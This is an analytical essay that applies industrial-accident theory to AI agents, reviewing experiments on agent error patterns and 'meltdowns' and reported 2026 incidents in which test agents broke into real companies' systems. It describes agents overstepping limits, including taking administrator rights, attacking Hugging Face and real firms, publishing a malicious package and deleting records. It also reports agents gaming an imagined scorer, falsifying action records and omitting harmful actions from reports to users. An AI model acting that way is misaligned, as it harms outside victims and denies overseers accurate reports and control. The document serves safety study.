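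Systems of this kind combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that the parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't understand at the time. Tight coupling means that each step follows the last within a limited time, so there is little chance to pause or find a substitute. *Normal Accidents* uses a dam as an example of tight coupling, because one failed component brings down others. It classes a university as complex but loosely coupled, because someone can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a mistaken decision. It classes nuclear power plants as both complex and tightly coupled. A summary of the book on AHRQ PSNet, a US patient-safety site, puts hospitals in the same category as nuclear plants.

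The accident at Three Mile Island began on March 28, 1979, when a pump that supplied water to the steam generator failed. Closed valves blocked both backup supplies. Pressure in the reactor rose and a relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open. According to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, instruments indicated to the staff that the valve had closed. A light on the control panel actually showed only that the power used to open the valve was off.

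The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and over a third of the reactor's cooling water escaped in the first 100 minutes. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that no instrument measured the water level in the core. Operators relied on the level in the pressuriser, a connected vessel, and because it was high, they assumed the core was covered. They cut back the emergency pumps that were adding water, and the core overheated. Eight days later, the NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) listed six human, design and mechanical failures, none of which would explain the meltdown on its own.

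The partial meltdown killed nobody. Marsh (2023), in *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown*, classes it as a near miss and puts its cost at $973 million. So complexity and tight coupling can produce an accident, but the death toll also depends on how much dangerous material or energy the system holds and whether anything contains it.

Perrow was pessimistic about the usual remedies, such as warnings and backups, because they add parts and therefore interactions. At Chernobyl in 1986, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. He also thought these systems make contradictory demands on their managers. Unpredictable interactions require operators who can act on their own judgement, while tight coupling requires central control, because one operator's action quickly affects everyone else's work.

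Perrow's theory of normal accidents covers fewer disasters than its popular use suggests. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that Perrow, in the 1999 edition of his book, did not count Bhopal, Challenger or Chernobyl as normal accidents. He blamed serious management failures that the technology had not made inevitable. Even Three Mile Island had a precedent. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water.

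### Whether good organisations can avoid them

Some researchers studied organisations that did dangerous work but rarely had accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and argued that good practice can keep a complex system safe. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) summarises what these high-reliability organisations do. They investigate small irregularities and value maintenance as well as invention. Several people share responsibility for checking the work, but it is clear who decides. After a failure, the organisations try to improve the system before they blame anyone.

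The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of the American nuclear arsenal. He chose a hard case for Perrow, since no accidental nuclear war had occurred. That fact alone couldn't settle the question, so Sagan studied close calls and what the military learned from them. High-reliability theorists would have expected few dangerous incidents and honest efforts to learn from them. Sagan found many incidents, some caused by the safeguards themselves, and organisations that often protected their reputations instead of learning.

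A B-52 carrying hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule air base in Greenland in 1968. Bombers flew there so that, if contact with the base was lost, they could check whether its early-warning radar had survived. Sagan pointed out that if the plane had hit the base and a bomb had gone off, the explosion would have looked like an attack and could have caused the kind of false alarm the flights were meant to prevent.

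Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the record better, and I find his method more convincing than a count of disasters avoided. Better practice can still help, though, and may be part of the reason the arsenal went decades without an accidental war.

Some accidents fit neither theory. *Machine Failing* (2024) describes a Patriot missile-defence battery whose tracking lost precision when its computer ran for a long time without a restart. In 1991 the battery failed to stop a missile that killed 28 American soldiers. Specialists understood the fault and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect anyone to run the computer for so long. The software's makers and its users knew too little about each other's work. An AI company that sells an agent to thousands of hospitals could easily have the same problem.

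### Accidents in which no part breaks

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, analyzes accidents by asking why nothing kept the system within safe limits, rather than which part failed. She models a system as a hierarchy of controllers, which may be people, software or institutions. Each controller gives commands, receives feedback and relies on a model of what it controls. An accident happens when the controllers' commands fail to keep the system within its safety constraints, which can occur even if every part meets its specification. NASA probably lost its Mars Polar Lander this way in 1999. The legs jolted as they unfolded, the sensors registered the jolt as designed, and the software treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air.

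System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, turns this idea into a procedure. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts it to systems trained by trial and error, sets out five steps:

1. Decide which losses to prevent and which states of the system could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, with its commands and feedback.
3. Find commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances.
4. Work out how a controller might come to give them.
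5. Write requirements that rule them out.

Two AI agents might manage the cooling of a chemical reactor. The maintenance agent takes the backup pump out of service because the main pump is healthy. The energy agent slows the main pump because it treats the backup as available. Each decision is sensible given the information each agent has, but together they leave the reactor without enough cooling. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the loss is a deadly release of gas and the hazard is too little cooling. The unsafe command is shutting off one pump while the other is slow, and it occurs because neither agent receives feedback about the other's plans. The remedy is an interlock that blocks this command. Making either agent more capable would not help if it still had no information about what the other was doing.

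Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply the method to AI and also argue that an AI might work exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard. Their framework covers one simple kind of control structure and does not yet deal fully with several interacting agents, so it doesn't apply to the two pumps. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) extends the analysis to the most advanced AI systems and turns each hazard into a constraint that the system must never enter that dangerous state. STPA considers the worst case and assigns no probabilities, so it can find the pump problem before anyone dies but can't estimate how often it would happen.

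### Do AI agents make systems more accident-prone?

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) predicted more normal accidents as AI components became more complex and took on broader roles, because operators would understand less of what was happening. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) accepted that accidents are hard to avoid and urged organisations to focus on keeping them from becoming catastrophes.

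More recent work looks at groups of agents. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) uses the term "Emergent Systemic Risk Horizon" for the point at which individually reliable agents become unstable together. *EAIR* (2026) examines what gets lost in handovers between agents in companies, an approach similar to Leveson's. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns of "strong coupling", in which agents are so close and so similar that bad behaviour spreads quickly among them. This differs from Perrow's tight coupling, which concerns time and slack. It is nearer to common-mode failure, in which many copies fail at once for the same reason. A hospital could have strong coupling without tight coupling if all its agents ran on one model but every order waited a day for approval.

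Agents can also make a system safer in Perrow's terms. They can read every sensor at once, where the staff at Three Mile Island faced many confusing alarms, and software changes are often easy to reverse. The effect depends on how people use them. An agent that drafts a maintenance plan for an engineer adds little coupling, but one that adjusts pumps every second adds a great deal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that an organisation can produce dangerous outcomes with no malicious person and no misaligned AI, but says that anyone who applies Perrow's theory to a particular deployment must identify the interactions involved. Much writing on multi-agent risk does not yet identify them.

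Perrow and Sagan give reasons to be wary of a popular safeguard, using a second AI to monitor the first. If both run on the same model, they may miss the same problems. The monitor can also cause new problems, for example by shutting down a cooling system because of a false alarm.

### Organisations that get used to warning signs

Perrow emphasised interactions that nobody foresaw, but Kroll and colleagues argue that in most famous disasters people knew about the hazards and did not act on them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how this happens in her 1996 study of the Challenger accident, and called it the normalisation of deviance. People break a safety rule, nothing bad follows, and after enough repetitions they regard the practice as normal.

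*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) identifies four mechanisms behind this drift. Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle. Past success gives false assurance because people take the absence of disaster as proof of safety. Structural secrecy keeps warnings from people who could act on them, usually because of ordinary division of labour rather than deliberate concealment. Independent oversight weakens as regulators come to trust the companies they regulate.

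On the night before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets argued by teleconference that the seals might fail in the freezing weather. By then, engineers who wanted a delay had to prove that the launch was unsafe, when NASA should have had to prove that it was safe. The engineers' managers and NASA overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts. The sociologist Diane Vaughan thought the managers believed the launch was safe, because damaged seals had come to seem normal, and were not knowingly risking lives to keep to the schedule.

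Boeing's 737 MAX shows the erosion of oversight more clearly. To compete with Airbus quickly and cheaply, Boeing put larger engines on an old design and added software, MCAS, that could push the nose down to compensate for the changed handling. MCAS was at first a minor system for rare situations. Boeing then gave it more authority and let it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work for the Federal Aviation Administration, and FAA managers overruled some of their own engineers' concerns. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing also cited the system's success on a military tanker, although it worked differently on the 737 MAX in key ways that Boeing did not tell pilots about. The two crashes followed in October 2018 and March 2019.

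Barkett and colleagues see all four mechanisms in AI companies. The companies race one another, treat benchmark scores and uneventful releases as evidence of safety, and write and enforce most of their own safety rules. Something similar could happen among the people who supervise agents. An operator who has approved 5,000 of an agent's requests without trouble may stop reading them, and may then approve one that disables an alarm. According to the theory, the danger grows during a long run without accidents, even as a simple statistical estimate of the risk falls.

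### How far the analogy goes

Barkett and colleagues chose their cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they admit that the cases cannot show how often such drift ends in disaster. A review they cite covered 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, and found signs of normalised deviance in every sector. But if nearly every organisation drifts and few have disasters, drift alone is a poor predictor of disaster. Of their three main cases, only the 737 MAX crashes, which killed 189 and 157 people, cross the threshold of 50 deaths. Challenger killed seven people and Three Mile Island killed nobody.

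Aerospace engineers could inspect a rubber seal and measure the damage, but it is often unclear whether an AI's odd behaviour is a warning or just normal variation. Barkett and colleagues suggest that this could make drift in AI companies harder to spot, but it also makes the claim that drift is happening harder to check. They also acknowledge that AI companies discuss their own risks far more than NASA or Boeing did. The departures of safety researchers and changes to safety policies fit their theory, but would also fit companies learning as they go.

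Barkett and colleagues propose a way to tell these explanations apart. They expect a company that is learning to change its safety policy after new information about risk emerges, and a company whose standards are drifting to loosen its policy after competitors act. Researchers could test this on the published versions of the policies, though Barkett and colleagues have not yet done so. The same test would be harder to run on the chemical plants, utilities and hospitals that use AI agents, because they rarely publish their rules for those agents.

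## Experiments on how AI agents fail

An AI that pursued a flawed objective perfectly, as in the model by Marklund and colleagues, would make the same mistake every time. Two studies from 2026 offer evidence on whether real systems fail this way. The first measured how consistent AI models' errors are, and the second recorded what agents did when they met an ordinary problem, such as a missing file.

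### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave AI models the same questions many times and measured how much their mistakes varied. They relied on a standard result in statistics, which splits a system's average squared error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the system's average answer and the right answer. Variance is the average squared distance between its individual answers and its own average. Error incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

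Error incoherence = Variance / Error

Suppose a controller has to hold a tank at a set pressure. If the pressure is always 2 units too high, the controller's squared bias is 4, its variance is 0 and its error incoherence is 0. If the pressure is randomly 2 units too high half the time and 2 units too low the other half, the average is right, so the squared bias is 0, the variance is 4 and the error incoherence is 1. The mean squared error is 4 in both cases. If the pressure is 3 units too high or 1 unit too low with equal probability, the squared bias is 1, the variance is 4 and the error incoherence is 0.8.

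On tasks that an agent either passes or fails, the same formula gives a higher error incoherence to agents that fail less often. Suppose a failed run is scored as 1, a successful run is scored as 0, and a fraction p of the runs fail. The average score is p, so the squared bias is p², the variance is p(1 − p) and the total error is p. Error incoherence is therefore 1 − p, which is 0.1 for an agent that fails 90% of the time and 0.99 for one that fails 1% of the time.

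### Longer reasoning, less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family in the summer of 2025, so newer models may behave differently. They used two multiple-choice tests, one of graduate-level science (GPQA) and one of general knowledge (MMLU). They also used SWE-bench, in which an agent tries to fix real software problems, and recorded which automatic checks its code passed. In addition, they asked the models about topics such as self-preservation and willingness to accept new goals. They collected at least 30 answers to most questions and, on the multiple-choice tests, also varied the worked examples in the prompt.

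In every setting, the errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Part of the reason could be that harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues compared runs on the same question, separating those above the median length from those below it. Errors were much less consistent in the longer runs, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

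Long reasoning may still be a symptom of error incoherence rather than a cause, because a model may reason for longer in runs that have already gone wrong. Users can set a reasoning budget, which controls how much thinking a model does. If long reasoning caused incoherence, larger budgets should have increased it, but they slightly reduced it in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

The results on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions, but slightly less consistent or about the same on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. The researchers also reported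 an older survey in which one group ranked animals, organisations, humans and AI models by intelligence and another ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, but the rankings are only people's opinions.

Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They make an exception for training objectives that don't match what people want, unlike the objective in their tests. They expect the bias from such objectives to dominate as better models eliminate their other errors. Marklund and colleagues analysed a similar case, so the two accounts conflict less than they first appear to.

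### What the critics said

Online critics of the study objected first to the word "incoherence", which in ordinary speech suggests an inability to carry out a plan. Under the study's measure, even a brilliant model that makes few errors is almost entirely incoherent if those errors follow no pattern. A model that gives the same wrong answer to every question is perfectly coherent. The researchers accepted that the word had caused confusion and now write "error incoherence". Their revised summary also explains that the measure describes the pattern of a model's errors rather than how often they occur.

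The difference matters for safety. If a new model cuts total error from 10 to 1 while error incoherence rises from 0.2 to 0.9, its variance falls from 2 to 0.9, so even its random errors are smaller than before.

Another objection was that the main finding is trivial, because everyone makes more random mistakes on harder tasks. This seems too harsh, since comparing long and short runs on the same question largely removes differences in difficulty. More failure also does not automatically mean more incoherence. On a pass-or-fail task, the measure of incoherence falls as failures become more common.

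A third critic argued that the measure mixes several kinds of failure. An agent may lose track of a safety instruction it read thousands of words earlier. It may never look for a warning it could have found with one more query. Or it may know about the danger and go ahead because its training taught it the wrong priorities. The critic expected the first kind to account for most of the incoherence on long tasks, and suggested repeating the instruction just before the decision to see whether the failure disappears. The result would help prevent accidents, because a reminder could stop the first kind of failure but not the last. It would also show whether an agent failed to foresee a harm or disregarded it.

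The most serious criticism is about extrapolating from these tests to catastrophe. The small models in the imitation experiment failed because they lacked ability, which is little evidence of what a very capable system would be inclined to do. Critics also worried that a deceptive AI might look harmlessly erratic during testing. One researcher replied that a deceptive AI would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome people did not want. He added that trends measured on small AI systems have often held for large ones, and that he trusted such trends more than thought experiments. Another researcher agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for far more capable systems.

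The reply about deception works only if the AI misbehaves often. An agent that deliberately sabotages one run in 1,000 has an error incoherence of 0.999 on a pass-or-fail test, because rare failures look random whatever causes them. The appeal to trends is also weak, since the trend with model size was inconsistent.

Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, accepts the measurements but rejects the conclusion people might draw from them, that they should concentrate on preventing erratic accidents. She argues that a system can stay consistent and pass its checks while its outputs slowly drift away from reality. She has a commercial interest in this problem because she founded a firm with a method for detecting such drift. Her evidence is a 2025 study of nearly 1,000 AI medical devices, in which 43% of recalls came within a year of authorisation and devices without clinical trials were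 disproportionately likely to be recalled. This suggests poor testing before sale more than slow drift. She is right that the measure needs a known correct answer, but where one exists, repeating the measurement later would reveal drift as growing bias.

The comparison with industrial accidents is also weaker than it seems, because many of those accidents came after similar failures. Hot gas had eroded the space shuttle's seals on flights before the Challenger accident, and the kind of valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island had already done so at a plant in Ohio. Investigators could have found both faults by looking for repeated errors.

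### When many copies make the same mistake

Companies can run thousands of copies of one model, so the consistency of its errors affects how large an accident can become. If 100 copies each control a power station and every copy sets the output 2 megawatts too high, the grid receives 200 megawatts too much. If each copy instead errs by 2 megawatts in a random direction, independently of the others, most of the errors cancel and the total is typically off by about 20 megawatts.

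Errors cannot cancel if each one does its damage locally. Low pressure at one chemical plant does not make a burst tank at another any less deadly. But independence still makes it less likely that many accidents happen together and cause mass casualties. Suppose 100 plants each use a copy of the same agent, and each copy has a 1% chance per day of an error that kills six people. The average is six deaths a day whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, the chance of more than 50 deaths on one day is less than one in a million. If all the copies make the error on the same days, 600 people die on one day in 100.

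Bias can cause common-mode failure, in which many copies of a model fail in the same way. If a model reliably misreads a certain kind of sensor fault, every copy that encounters the fault will misread it. A heatwave or a faulty software update could create the same conditions at many plants at once. High error incoherence, meaning that errors are mostly inconsistent rather than systematic, can therefore make copies less likely to fail together, though it makes any single copy harder to predict.

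Operators can reduce random errors by asking several copies of a model and combining their answers. Hägele and colleagues tested this with o4-mini on the science questions, averaging up to 32 answers. The variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, as theory predicts, but the bias did not change. The researchers doubt that the method suits agents acting in the real world, where they often can't undo a step and try again. An operator could still ask several copies for a recommendation before one of them acts, but if the copies share a bias, their agreement will make the operator more confident in a wrong answer.

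Buying agents from different companies should help, but perhaps less than operators expect. Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that different models make more similar errors as they become larger and more capable.

### Accidental meltdowns

Besides making random errors, agents can fail by trying too hard to get past an ordinary obstacle. Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of failure in *Agent Meltdowns*. They call it an accidental meltdown, meaning unsafe or harmful behaviour in response to a harmless error, with no attacker involved.

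Jha and colleagues gave agents simple office tasks, such as summarising a file or analysing data from a web page, and simulated one of seven everyday errors. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and xAI with four software systems that turn a model into an agent by connecting it to tools (OpenAI Codex, Magentic-One, Claw Code and HAL Generalist Agent). They also ran a small pilot with Anthropic's Claude Code and the model Opus 4.8.

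Of 2,000 runs with a simulated error, 1,297 (64.9%) included at least one behaviour of medium or high severity, and those runs averaged two each. The rate depended heavily on the error. These are the figures for the 1,920 runs outside the pilot:

| Simulated error | Runs | Runs with medium- or high-severity behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Website refuses because of too many requests | 180 | 91.7% |
| File requires administrator rights | 180 | 89.4% |
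| File is missing | 180 | 80.6% |
| Agent lacks permission to read the file | 180 | 80.0% |
| Web page does not exist | 840 | 69.5% |
| Web page arrives incomplete | 180 | 14.4% |
| Program needs a missing component | 180 | 10.6% |

Weighting each error equally would lower the overall rate only slightly, to about 62%. The errors caused most of the problematic behaviour. In 406 successful runs of the same kinds of task with no error, Jha and colleagues found one behaviour of medium severity and none of high severity.

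A language model, GPT-5.4 mini, graded the severity of the behaviour using guidance the researchers wrote and revised. Low severity meant a narrow action with negligible risk, medium meant a broader action or more than negligible risk, and high meant a substantial consequence for privacy, security, safety or people outside the task. On a sample of 260 behaviours, human experts agreed with its severity grades 89.2% of the time. A second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with GPT-5.4 mini 82% of the time about whether a run contained a meltdown.

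The grades are strict in some respects. The guidance ruled out a low grade for any attempt to get round a website's limits. In the two tests with protected files, the user had asked for the contents of those files, so some users might have accepted the agent's use of administrator rights. A plan could also count even if the agent never carried it out, though the agents usually tried to carry out their plans. With GPT-5, they attempted 74% to 98% of the behaviours they had planned, depending on the software, and 58% to 85% of those attempts succeeded.

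Agents left about half of the medium- and high-severity behaviours out of their final reports to the user. They failed to mention 41% even of those they had completed. More reasoning didn't help. When Jha and colleagues ran GPT-5 at four levels of reasoning effort, meltdowns occurred at all of them. Some kinds, such as taking administrator rights, generally became more common as effort increased.

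Agents searched through unrelated files, revealed private information, weakened security settings and prepared emails to strangers. These harms were digital, but one early trial also had consequences offline. While looking for a file that did not exist, an agent collected other files from a researcher's public pages, including one that contained test questions about biological weapons. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account, and the university's administration and campus security became involved.

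A less dramatic run better shows how a deadly accident could happen. The agent could not find the data it was meant to analyse, so it retrieved a page of search results, treated the page's code as a table of numbers and reported that the analysis had succeeded. If a temperature reading went missing at a chemical plant and an agent substituted unrelated data in the same way, staff could believe that a reactor was cool when nobody had measured its temperature.

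Stopping an agent early prevents some meltdowns but also cuts short many successful runs. Jha and colleagues estimated that a limit of three steps would have prevented about 70% of meltdowns and cut short half of the successful, error-free runs. A limit of ten steps would have prevented 20% of meltdowns and cut short about 11% of the successful runs.

### Competence, inconsistency or persistence

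According to the research so far, an agent might cause an accident by pursuing a flawed objective too effectively, by behaving too erratically to pursue any objective reliably, or by persisting when it should stop and ask for help.

Persistence has the most direct support, because Jha and colleagues compared the same tasks with and without errors. Their Claude Code pilot also compared ordinary runs with runs in a mode that tells the agent to continue until it reaches a goal. The agent showed 52 medium- and high-severity behaviours in that mode, up from 39 in ordinary runs, and 35 of them succeeded, up from 26. Each group had only 40 runs, so the result is only suggestive. Runs with meltdowns were also longer than other runs with errors, but longer runs give an agent more chances to do something unsafe.

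The finding that errors become less consistent on longer tasks supports the second account. The meltdown results are evidence against it, at least for some obstacles. When a website refused further requests, agents misbehaved in 91.7% of runs. If each run scores 1 for a meltdown and 0 otherwise, the formula for pass-or-fail tasks gives an error incoherence of about 0.08, and separating the results by model and software could only lower that figure. It was therefore easy to predict that an agent would overstep. How it would do so was harder to predict, but still partly predictable, since Codex produced 94 of the 110 false or unsupported claims even though the model was GPT-5 in every case. This is encouraging for engineers because predictable failures are easier to find in testing.

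Some evidence fits the competence account. Jha and colleagues recorded 13 kinds of behaviour, five of which became steadily more common as OpenAI's models became more capable, although they tested most models on fewer runs than GPT-5. The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber safeguards off, completed unrequested attacks on outside software in 29.2% of simulated runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. The institute cautioned that GPT-6 Astra may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation.

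OpenAI reports the opposite trend in its own tests of realistic browsing and office work, where GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take unauthorised or destructive actions. Both results could be right, since an agent may become more careful in familiar work and more dangerous in a setting that rewards breaking in. Neither result cleanly tests the competence account, because OpenAI's successive models differ in training, and so perhaps in objectives, as well as in ability.

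The accounts imply different precautions. Combining several answers helps with erratic errors, but not when the answers share a tendency to push past obstacles. Training agents to stop when they are blocked reduces that tendency, but it does not correct an objective that rewards the wrong result, because an agent can pursue such an objective without ever being blocked. An operator who does not know which kind of failure to expect needs limits on what the agent can physically do, such as a pressure valve that no software can override.

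### From unsafe actions to deaths

None of these experiments measured deaths or gave an agent control of anything that could kill. The error study scored answers and code, and the meltdown study scored risks to privacy and security. To estimate deaths, researchers would also need to know how often agents in real use encounter such errors, how often an unsafe action reaches dangerous equipment, and how often physical safeguards then fail.

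Jha and colleagues put an error into all 2,000 runs. If a comparable error occurred in only one task in 100 in ordinary use, the same agents would misbehave in about 0.65% of tasks. At a company that ran a million tasks a day, that would still be about 6,500 cases daily. Even if almost all of them were harmless, the rest could be dangerous.

Small experiments can also miss rare failures. Asking a question thirty times will almost never reveal an error that occurs once in 10,000 attempts, but an agent that adjusts a valve every minute makes about 10,000 decisions a week. The power industry already trains staff on simulators that reproduce equipment faults. Researchers could put agents in the same simulators, introduce a stuck valve or failed sensor, and count how often the simulated plant releases something that would have killed people.

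## What AI agents have done outside their instructions in real systems

No agent in the experiments so far had control of anything that could kill. In 2026, however, agents that AI companies were testing broke into other organisations' live systems. The break-ins were unintended and killed no one. They are the best available evidence of how an agent behaves when its actions have real victims, because the agents were capable and recorded their reasoning, and investigators have read some of those records.

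### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of skill at attacking software. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. According to the instructions, any other route would fail. OpenAI had turned off its usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' maximum capability. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on an internal research model trained for persistence, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

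Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Agents given these tasks looked for another way to pass. They were supposed to work in isolation but discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared internal service. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of those they discussed there.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that between July 8 and July 13, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They used login credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, along with flaws in the company's software, to get further into its systems. They ran their own code in 41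 of the containers that process data on the company's live service, took production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

The two investigations disagree about what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI calls the attack reward hacking and believes the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR thinks most of the agents instead hoped that Hugging Face held clues about an automated scorer, because agents on the message board had already worked out how to produce the correct flags. They had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to reject any flag obtained the wrong way.

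METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%, though METR found the two hard to separate. In both cases, the agents were trying to pass a test. Hundreds of agents attacked a company for help with a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never turned on. If so, they could have submitted the flags they already had.

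Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided that the activity was malicious and did not take part. A third found that it could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and chose not to on ethical grounds, though it kept using the stolen credentials. None of the agents alerted a human, and METR found at most six that considered it.

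Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself. It cut off the agents' access on July 13 and disclosed the attack on July 16, having already reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on July 20, after an alert about other activity in its systems. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved with some caution.

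Signs had appeared earlier. In May, an agent that lacked a file wrote a note asking other agents to upload it. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run but advised that the run could continue. On July 4, the agents' traffic knocked out the service they were using to communicate. OpenAI replaced the service, fixed the flaws it had found and restarted the tests on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood the significance of the message board, although people below them had seen it. This fits what Barkett and colleagues call structural secrecy.

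METR's account is also limited, because its team spent only six days at OpenAI and could not run the research model that did most of the damage. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave much of it to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR says these agents made errors, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and might have misled the investigators without anyone noticing.

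### Four breaches by Anthropic's models

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs and reports that Claude models had broken into three organisations. In August, the company found a fourth incident in runs that this search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The same outside partner had built the tests involved in all four incidents. The model had to retrieve a flag from a fictional company's machine. The prompt described everything as a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was connected. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could look.

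In one test, the fictional target company had the same name as a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target, found the real company online and attacked it in four runs. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had also deleted records. In all four runs, the model identified the company as real at some point but continued the attack.

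Claude Mythos 5 came across instructions telling staff of a fictional company to install a software package that did not exist. It created a harmful package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. PyPI's security system removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. One was a malware scanner at a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from it to get into the company's database.

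An internal research model, unable to reach its target, scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real and unrelated to the exercise. In the fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic judged the first three incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had been told that nothing around them was real. It withdrew that judgement in September after a longer investigation, and now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify carrying on.

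The change of mind is based on experiments as well as a second reading of the records. Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original runs and edited the evidence they saw. When the edits made the signs of a real internet clearer, Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but its behaviour hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model may have stopped by chance in the original run, because it continued in most of the reruns.

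In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose rather than by misconfiguration, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains, and had run it without cyber safeguards. The institute counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs.

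### Power-seeking, recklessness or badly designed tests

People can reasonably interpret these incidents as ordinary failures of test design, as early power-seeking, or as the work of agents that pursue a task with little regard for its limits.

Test design explains much of this behavior. OpenAI gave persistent agents impossible tasks and large budgets, and Anthropic's models worked from false information about their surroundings. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been sealed off as intended. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that its customers get, which suggests that clear limits work. But running a hundred times as many agents would cancel out a hundredfold reduction in the rate.

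Poor design also does not explain how the agents responded to the opportunity once they were outside. OpenAI's agents knew that Hugging Face was off limits, and Opus 4.7 knew that it was attacking a real company. The British test had no hidden internet connection that could explain what happened.

OpenAI's agents plainly sought power on a small scale, though the strength of the evidence for power-seeking depends on how broadly the term is defined. Of the 100 agents whose reasoning METR classified, 66 showed a general interest in credentials or shared infrastructure, and many had no clear idea of how Hugging Face would help them. Some wrote in their reasoning about building up capabilities for the whole group. The agents had also obtained administrator rights over the service that carried their messages.

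However, there is no sign that the agents wanted lasting control of anything. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs and could only yield information useful to others. One with a large budget left reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" and agreed to be sacrificed. An agent focused on its own survival would be unlikely to do this, though a group can accumulate power even if its members are expendable. In its incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to coordinate or hide evidence. OpenAI's agents did try to falsify the records of their actions, but nearly always to fool an automated scorer they imagined, and seldom to deceive people.

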